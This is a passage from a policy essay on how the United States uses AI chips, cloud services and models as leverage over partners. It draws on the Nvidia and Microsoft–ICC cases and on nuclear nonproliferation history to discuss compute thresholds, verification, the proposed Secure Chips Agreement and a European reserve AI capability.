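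The Commerce Department also lost some of its authority because of the scandal. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and are already investigating Nvidia's sales to China, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*. Nvidia will probably find it harder to get another reversal.

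### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

Nvidia tried to keep a customer that Washington wanted to restrict, whereas Microsoft's critics accuse it of dropping a customer too readily. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The sanctions barred American companies from doing business with him.

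That May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied in June that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Both accounts can be true if Khan lost his email while the rest of the court kept its service. They do not show whether Microsoft insisted on the disconnection or the court chose it to protect everyone else's access.

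Only weeks earlier, Smith had promised Europeans that Microsoft would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. The promise did little to help one sanctioned official. In October 2025 the ICC decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. By September 2026 it had decided to stop using all systems owned by companies under American jurisdiction, according to the Russian trade publication CNews.

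*US Sanctions And Threat To Independent International Justice* (Kumar and Tiwari, 2026) explains that on 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself, going further than its earlier measures against individual officials. *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) says the court and its supporters have six months to respond to an American ultimatum.

Microsoft's part in this second round is also unclear. Two weeks before the new sanctions, Gert-Jan Knops, a defence lawyer at the court, said that Microsoft had ended its cooperation, according to a Russian news agency report relayed in Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026). But the court was already planning to leave Microsoft, and American law may not have required a break. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), citing a Dutch newspaper, reports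 that on the day of the sanctions the US Treasury issued a licence, with no end date, that lets American technology companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software. The State Department said it often grants exemptions where they serve American economic and security interests.

If that report is right, the US government chose not to use the court's dependence on American software, even though it was trying to hurt the court. The government may have wanted to avoid frightening Microsoft's other foreign customers, but no official has said so.

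Some companies withdrew without being ordered to. CNews reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court amid fear of American sanctions. Lawyers call this over-compliance. It makes a threat more painful than Washington intended and an American promise harder to keep. After the 2015 nuclear deal, many large European banks stayed out of Iran even though Washington had lifted the relevant sanctions and encouraged them to return. In the yielding condition, over-compliance raises q, because a customer that satisfies the government may still lose its supplier.

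### Headquarters and production

A company's home government and the government of the country where it operates have different kinds of power over it. Liu and Turobov, the Cambridge researchers who mapped the AI supply chain, therefore record two kinds of position. A country has a headquarters-linked position if a company based there supplies something, wherever the company makes it. It has a territorial position if someone mines, makes or delivers it inside the country's borders, whoever owns the business. Vietnam, for example, has a territorial position in chip assembly and testing.

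A company's home government can fine it, prosecute its managers and forbid its exports, but cannot send inspectors into a factory abroad without the host government's permission. The host government can close the factory or stop its shipments, but may lack the designs, software and spare parts to run it. In 2025, for example, the Dutch government controlled the headquarters of the chipmaker Nexperia but not its factories in China.

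Even a country with both the headquarters and the factory needs a law that lets it give companies orders. The United States has both for many cloud services and AI models, yet lawyers doubted that existing law covered the June order to Anthropic. The United States can also put pressure on companies based elsewhere. ProcoliX, a Dutch company, feared American sanctions because a sanctioned company can lose its bank and its American suppliers.

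American rules now apply both tests. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule covers data centre customers based on where they or their ultimate parent companies have their headquarters, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also applies by destination. It requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries but exempts American-owned data centres there, evidently because Washington trusts an American headquarters more than a friendly territory.

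### Do companies weaken American leverage or build it?

The case that companies weaken American leverage rests mainly on Nvidia. A threat to withhold chips is less believable if the seller can persuade the president to lift the restriction three months later. Chip companies also opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, whose limits would have given partners a reason to bargain. When Washington allowed H200 sales to China, it undercut its own request that the Dutch and Japanese give up revenue from China.

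Nvidia's influence had limits, though. It never got permission to sell China its newest chips, and the administration tightened the rules within days of Huang's resignation. Governments can also undermine their own threats without a company like Nvidia involved. In the 1980s, Washington gave Pakistan far larger exceptions because it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

The opposite claim is that companies spread a dependence that no government could have built. This is persuasive for cloud services, since few foreign ministries would have put their email on computers run by an American government agency, but many put it on Microsoft's. Nvidia's chips became nearly as common. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) reports that developers trained 100 of 103 Chinese AI models counted for 2024 on American hardware.

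The White House wants to repeat this with the whole range of American AI technology. Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, compares the plan with Huawei's success in selling 5G telephone networks. AI Frontiers objects that a country with Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's software, whereas Nvidia's chips can run anyone's models, including Chinese ones. Dean Ball, who helped write the American export programme, has acknowledged that data centres the United States subsidises abroad could end up running Chinese models. He suggests that American developers should work with the chip suppliers to build and run AI services there.

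The objection is right about models but weaker about chips. A customer that has written its programs for Nvidia's software will find it expensive to switch to Huawei, even if it runs a Chinese model. It also needs new chips every few years. Private sales therefore build lasting dependence on American hardware as long as the buyer accepts it, which China no longer does. Huang said in an interview that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero and that American policy had "already largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*. He was right that the controls encouraged China to replace Nvidia. But Beijing kept restricting imports after Washington relaxed the controls, so allowing more sales would probably not have restored the old dependence.

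Partners are less hostile than China and have fewer substitutes for American technology, so they will probably tolerate their dependence for longer. American companies both strengthen and weaken US leverage over them. The companies raise L, the harm from losing American supplies, by selling so much, but they lower p, the chance that Washington punishes defiance, by lobbying to keep their customers. The first effect seems larger so far, because partners bought American technology for two decades and Washington rarely tried to cut them off. Each cut-off makes it harder for the companies to find new customers who trust them.

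### Companies as allies in Washington

A partner can try to use this lobbying to its advantage. Leicht, who suggested trading data centres for access to models, advises partners to sign such deals with the companies and to avoid technology treaties with Washington, because an unrelated quarrel could easily wreck a treaty. If the US government tried to cut off an ally, a company with billions of dollars invested in that ally's data centres would have a strong reason to lobby for an exemption.

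How this affects American leverage depends on what the companies lobby for. In the invented example of an ally after the June ban, p was 0.5, q was 0.25 and L was 60, so American leverage and a complying ally's expected loss were both 15. If companies win exemptions mainly for allies that cooperate, q might fall to 0.1 and p only to 0.45. The complying ally's expected loss would then drop to 6, and American leverage would rise to 21. If the companies instead resist every cut-off equally hard, so that q is again 0.1 but p falls to 0.2, the expected loss and American leverage would both be 6.

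Companies have little reason to care whether a customer has cooperated with Washington, as Nvidia's lobbying to sell to China showed. US officials do, and will probably grant exemptions more readily to a cooperative ally. The result could therefore fall anywhere between the two examples.

The advice has some weaknesses for the partner too. A company can help only while it has influence. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the June order arrived, and it could not prevent it or get allies exempted. Nvidia had far better access, but lost its best advocate within a week. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes how Huang courted Washington, Taipei and Beijing at once. A company with customers in rival capitals may not put any one partner first.

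Companies and partner countries also want different things. Microsoft would have good reason to fight an order that cut off its Malaysian customers, but it has much less reason to help Malaysian competitors get their own chips, which would keep running if Microsoft lost.

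## Defining what is forbidden: nuclear weapons and AI capability

Pressure on a partner works best when both governments can tell whether the partner has done what Washington asked. Otherwise, a partner may lose American support despite complying, or keep it despite defying Washington. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington punishes 90 percent of the partners it judges to be in breach. If its judgments are always correct, then in the yielding condition p (the chance that a defiant partner is punished) is 0.9 and q (the chance that a compliant one is punished) is 0. If it misjudges 30 percent of defiant partners and 30 percent of compliant ones, p falls to 0.63 and q rises to 0.27. The gap between them shrinks from 0.9 to 0.36, so Washington loses 60 percent of its leverage even though the partner depends on it as much as before.

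In the nuclear cases, the United States usually asked partners for something it could see, such as the cancellation of South Korea's reprocessing contract. Most of its AI demands on partners have also been for visible actions, such as not shipping a lithography machine, removing Huawei equipment, or building a factory in Arizona. A demand that a partner limit what its AI systems can do would be much harder to define.

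### Where a bomb begins

A nuclear test looks like an ideal dividing line because a device either explodes or it doesn't, and other countries can detect the explosion. *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* (Hymans, 2010) defends the test as the main marker. Hymans was arguing against a growing habit of counting a state as a nuclear weapon state once it has enough material for one bomb, such as the IAEA's threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium.

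Both markers can mislead. A country can build a working bomb without testing it. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested that design. In 1977 American and Soviet pressure kept South Africa from using a test site it was preparing in the Kalahari desert, but South Africa then secretly built a handful of bombs. Counting material can instead overstate a country's capability. American intelligence judged in 1993 that North Korea probably had one or two weapons, because it was thought to have the plutonium. When North Korea tested a device in 2006, the yield was probably below one kiloton, and Hymans concludes that it still had no working bomb.

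Levite and Dalton (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* that the NPT forbids most members to "manufacture" nuclear weapons but never defines the word, which leaves room for dispute. They define a threshold state as one that stops short of a bomb but could have a first device within about three to six months of deciding to build one. They also distinguish deliberate hedging from nuclear latency, the capabilities a state accumulates through peaceful work, or military work for other purposes, without planning a weapons option.

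The United States has varied the nuclear limits it sets for its partners. In 1988 it consented to enrichment and reprocessing in Japan, though it had long opposed both in South Korea. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, the United States told Israel in 1968 that "physical possession and control" of nuclear arms would count as introducing them. But it soon accepted an arsenal that Israel neither tested nor declared.

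The same disagreement arose over Iran. President Barack Obama said in 2012 that the United States would not accept an Iranian nuclear weapon. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted to stop Iran earlier, at 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, when Iran would have been one or two months from having enough material for a bomb. Hymans and Gratias (2013), in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold*, prefer Obama's line because they expect Iran to test a bomb before relying on it. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, asked of an Iran that stopped just short of a weapon, "how do you tell that they have not assembled?" Netanyahu's line avoids that question, but it works only while inspectors can weigh the uranium, and they have not been able to do so at Iran's bombed sites since June 2025.

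The line between civilian and military nuclear work is less sharp than it looks, but the steps towards a bomb are few and physical, and the last ones have little civilian use. Levite and Dalton include enrichment above 20 percent and the casting of uranium or plutonium metal among these last steps. A government can demand that a partner never take them and still let it generate nuclear power.

### Why AI restraint is a matter of degree

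Regulators often measure the training of an AI model by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10^26 operations as the standard that had emerged for closer government scrutiny. That threshold is arbitrary, because a model trained with slightly more operations is at most slightly better. The number of chips a country holds and the number of people who can use a model also have no natural cutoff, and the Diffusion Rule's national cap of 50,000 chips was just as arbitrary. Washington cannot ask a partner to do without chips or models altogether, because ordinary commerce needs both.

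The computing needed for a given ability also falls as developers find better methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state accepts a limit of 10^26 operations per training run and that efficiency doubles every year.

| Years after the limit begins | Computing that a run at the limit would have needed at the start | Limit that would hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
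| 1 | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 8 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^25 |

After three years the state can reach what first took 8 × 10^26 operations, without ever breaking the limit.

Doubling is a cautious assumption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 to 6 times a year, which would multiply the effect of a fixed limit by 8 to 216 over three years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of 3 to 60 times a year.

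*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), however, describes an analysis in which nearly all the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 depended on training at large scale. Without the gains that depended on scale, efficiency improved only about 2.6 times. If that is right, small hidden clusters are less dangerous than the usual figures imply. This is less reassuring about a state that trains right up to the limit of 10^26 operations, because a run of that size is already very large.

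A government can deal with this by lowering the limit. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly, using broad capability tests to detect when a model matches an older one with less computing. They would not use such tests as the limit itself, because a test can miss a danger nobody thought to look for. The panel seems necessary, but it weakens the bargain, because a partner that accepts a revisable limit doesn't know what it will have to give up in three years and may suspect the panel of serving American companies.

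Lower limits also bring smaller data centres under inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must watch a growing amount of computing, or a large amount from the start. Barnett thinks the approach would fail altogether if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Time also weakens an agreement in another way. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two AI powers, one six months behind the other, in which both keep adding chips. A follower that broke the pause at the start would need 12 months to catch up, but one that broke it after two years would need only 5.7 months because it would have far more computing power ready to use. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader therefore has to notice a violation and respond. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops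 being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, and halving those costs extends this to about 32 months. These dates depend on assumed values, but the mechanism would also apply to a partner that promised restraint while its chip supply kept growing.

Compliance with a demand to give up a finished model would be even harder to check. Libya's centrifuges went to Tennessee, and trucks filled Taiwan's secret plant with concrete. But a model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and Barnett argues that a state may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy, even if it has. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Washington therefore has a much better chance of confirming compliance if it makes its demand before the training run.

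### Advancing in steps

When a forbidden capability comes in degrees, a large threat is less believable because no single small step seems to justify carrying it out. Suppose a partner could reach the capability in ten steps, each worth 10 to it. The partner would lose 100 if Washington cut off all American chips, but the cut-off would also hurt the United States, so Washington would impose it for a single step only 5 percent of the time. The partner's expected loss is 5, less than the 10 it gains, so it takes that step and then the next. A smaller penalty of 15 that Washington imposes 90 percent of the time would deter the partner, because the expected loss is 13.5.

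Pakistan advanced in roughly this way. In May 1984 American officials warned its foreign minister that the United States would have to end security aid if Pakistan assembled or tested a device, passed on the technology, violated safeguards or reprocessed fuel outside them, according to a document at the National Security Archive. That September President Reagan also asked General Zia to keep enrichment to 5 percent, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*. By June 1986 the head of the US arms control agency was writing that Zia had "lied to us again" about that limit, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Yet the aid continued until October 1990. The war in Afghanistan was probably the main reason, but the threatened penalty was also harder to impose because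 it meant ending all security aid.

Iran passed Netanyahu's enrichment line years before Israel attacked it in June 2025. Levite and Dalton find that governments facing a threshold state tend to put off deciding whether to attack, partly because they hope to get better information and partly because an attack might drive the state to build the bomb.

Washington can impose smaller penalties more easily with chips than with troops or treaties. Its small licences for the Gulf companies, for example, let it shrink or delay the next batch. Belfield describes chips with restricted networking, which a buyer could not join into a large training cluster, and chips that would slow down or stop unless their authorisation was regularly renewed. Suppliers could offer the restricted kind to a state they only partly trusted. But a determined government may accept small penalties and carry on. In the example,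 a partner that valued each step at 20 would accept a penalty of 15 every time, so Washington would still need a larger penalty in reserve.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would tie chip supply to verified commitments, as the NPT ties nuclear exports to inspection. An International AI Agency would set standards for how states regulate frontier training and would check that they comply. If a state failed the check, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to it until it complied again. Members would also promise not to use their own chips for "excessively risky" training runs.

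The agreement would start with a registry of advanced chips, and as few as six companies could report to it at first. Random audits would come next, followed by security features built into the chips. In the last stage, members would withhold chips from states outside the system. Belfield expects the threat of being cut off to matter because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state could not protect itself by stockpiling them.

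The agreement sets no numerical threshold for "large quantities" or "excessively risky" and has the agency decide whether a state complies. This is a sensible way to get a yes-or-no answer to a question of degree, because inspectors can check whether a government registered its chips, reported a training run and assessed the risks beforehand. But a state could follow every procedure and still train a model that alarms its neighbours, much as a threshold state can satisfy the IAEA.

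The threshold used in the procedure would also be contentious. Belfield says governments intend the 10^26 threshold to rise over time so that it continues to cover only a few frontier systems, whereas Barnett wants a limit that falls so that dangerous abilities stay out of reach. A rising threshold makes sense for deciding which developers deserve extra scrutiny, but a ban based on one would permit more every year. Belfield acknowledges that large efficiency gains would weaken the case for the scheme, and that withholding chips would encourage states to look for such gains.

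An independent agency that decided who complied could give partners more of the assurance they have lacked, because a change of president in Washington would matter less and q would fall. The United States would have to accept the agency's verdict even when it wanted to refuse a sale for other reasons. US treatment of Malaysia and Singapore in November 2026 suggests that it would be reluctant to do so.

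### A reserve ability for Europe

European governments could also borrow from nuclear history to reduce their own exposure. In May 2026, a month before the ban on Anthropic's models, *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposed that Europe acquire "AI latency". Europe would keep buying the best foreign models but maintain the ability to build a "good enough" one quickly if it lost access. The paper's example is Japan, which has the plutonium and the industry to make a bomb but has not made one. In Levite and Dalton's terms, the European plan is hedging because Europe would maintain this ability deliberately.

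A group of willing countries, each with a capable national laboratory or company, would start without waiting for the whole continent. They would

- run a permanent programme to adapt and compress leading open models,
- pay for shared data and computing on European soil,
- train people in every stage of building a model,
- buy open-source systems for government and practise switching between suppliers, and
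- agree in advance what kind of disruption would trigger a full effort.

This would cost far less than building a complete European technology industry, for which Ward-Jackson and McBride cite an estimate of $300 billion over a decade. Because the computing needed to reach a given ability falls over time, a European laboratory could match an older American model with a fraction of the computing originally used.

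The comparison with Japan is weaker in other respects. Plutonium stays usable for decades, and a bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city. A reserve model loses value as frontier models improve, so Europe would have to keep rebuilding it. Europe would still need American chips to do so, and would often start from an American or Chinese open model.

The reserve also would not give Europe the bargaining power of a threshold state. Levite and Dalton note that Sweden's exploration of nuclear weapons in the 1950s helped it obtain American nuclear cooperation and a tacit promise of protection, because Washington wanted Sweden to stop. Washington has less to fear from a second-best European model. The plan would mainly lower L, the harm Europe suffers from a cut-off. That is still worth having if the governments can agree on the trigger. Ward-Jackson and McBride want something like NATO's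 Article 5, and warn that without an agreed trigger Europe would be paralysed just when it needed to act.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Critics of nuclear models for AI have a strong case on verification. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues object that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation for inspectors to detect. They also object that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the release of a trained model, which can spread without further hardware exports. Others in Hatz's review point out that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules even with physical material. Baker replies that if inspectors concentrate on chips, the problem might shrink to a size that nuclear inspectors have handled before.

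Belfield adds that chips come from fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment does. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three companies. This is a good reason to think suppliers could withhold chips more effectively than nuclear equipment. It gives much less reason to think they could tell how a buyer uses chips it already has, which is where the nuclear comparison is weakest.

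A chip agreement also faces a political objection. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux, whose work Hatz summarises, thinks the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. If the present suppliers ran a chip agreement, China and large buyers such as Saudi Arabia could see it as another Baruch Plan. Belfield concedes that it might seem unfair, but points out that it would at least offer excluded states a way in, which the existing export controls on China do not.

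Some researchers draw on deterrence theory rather than the treaties. Hatz describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which each power's ability to attack its rivals' AI infrastructure would deter them from seeking dominance through superintelligent AI. But each government would have to decide which training runs counted as a bid for dominance, and its rival would have to guess that decision before starting a run.
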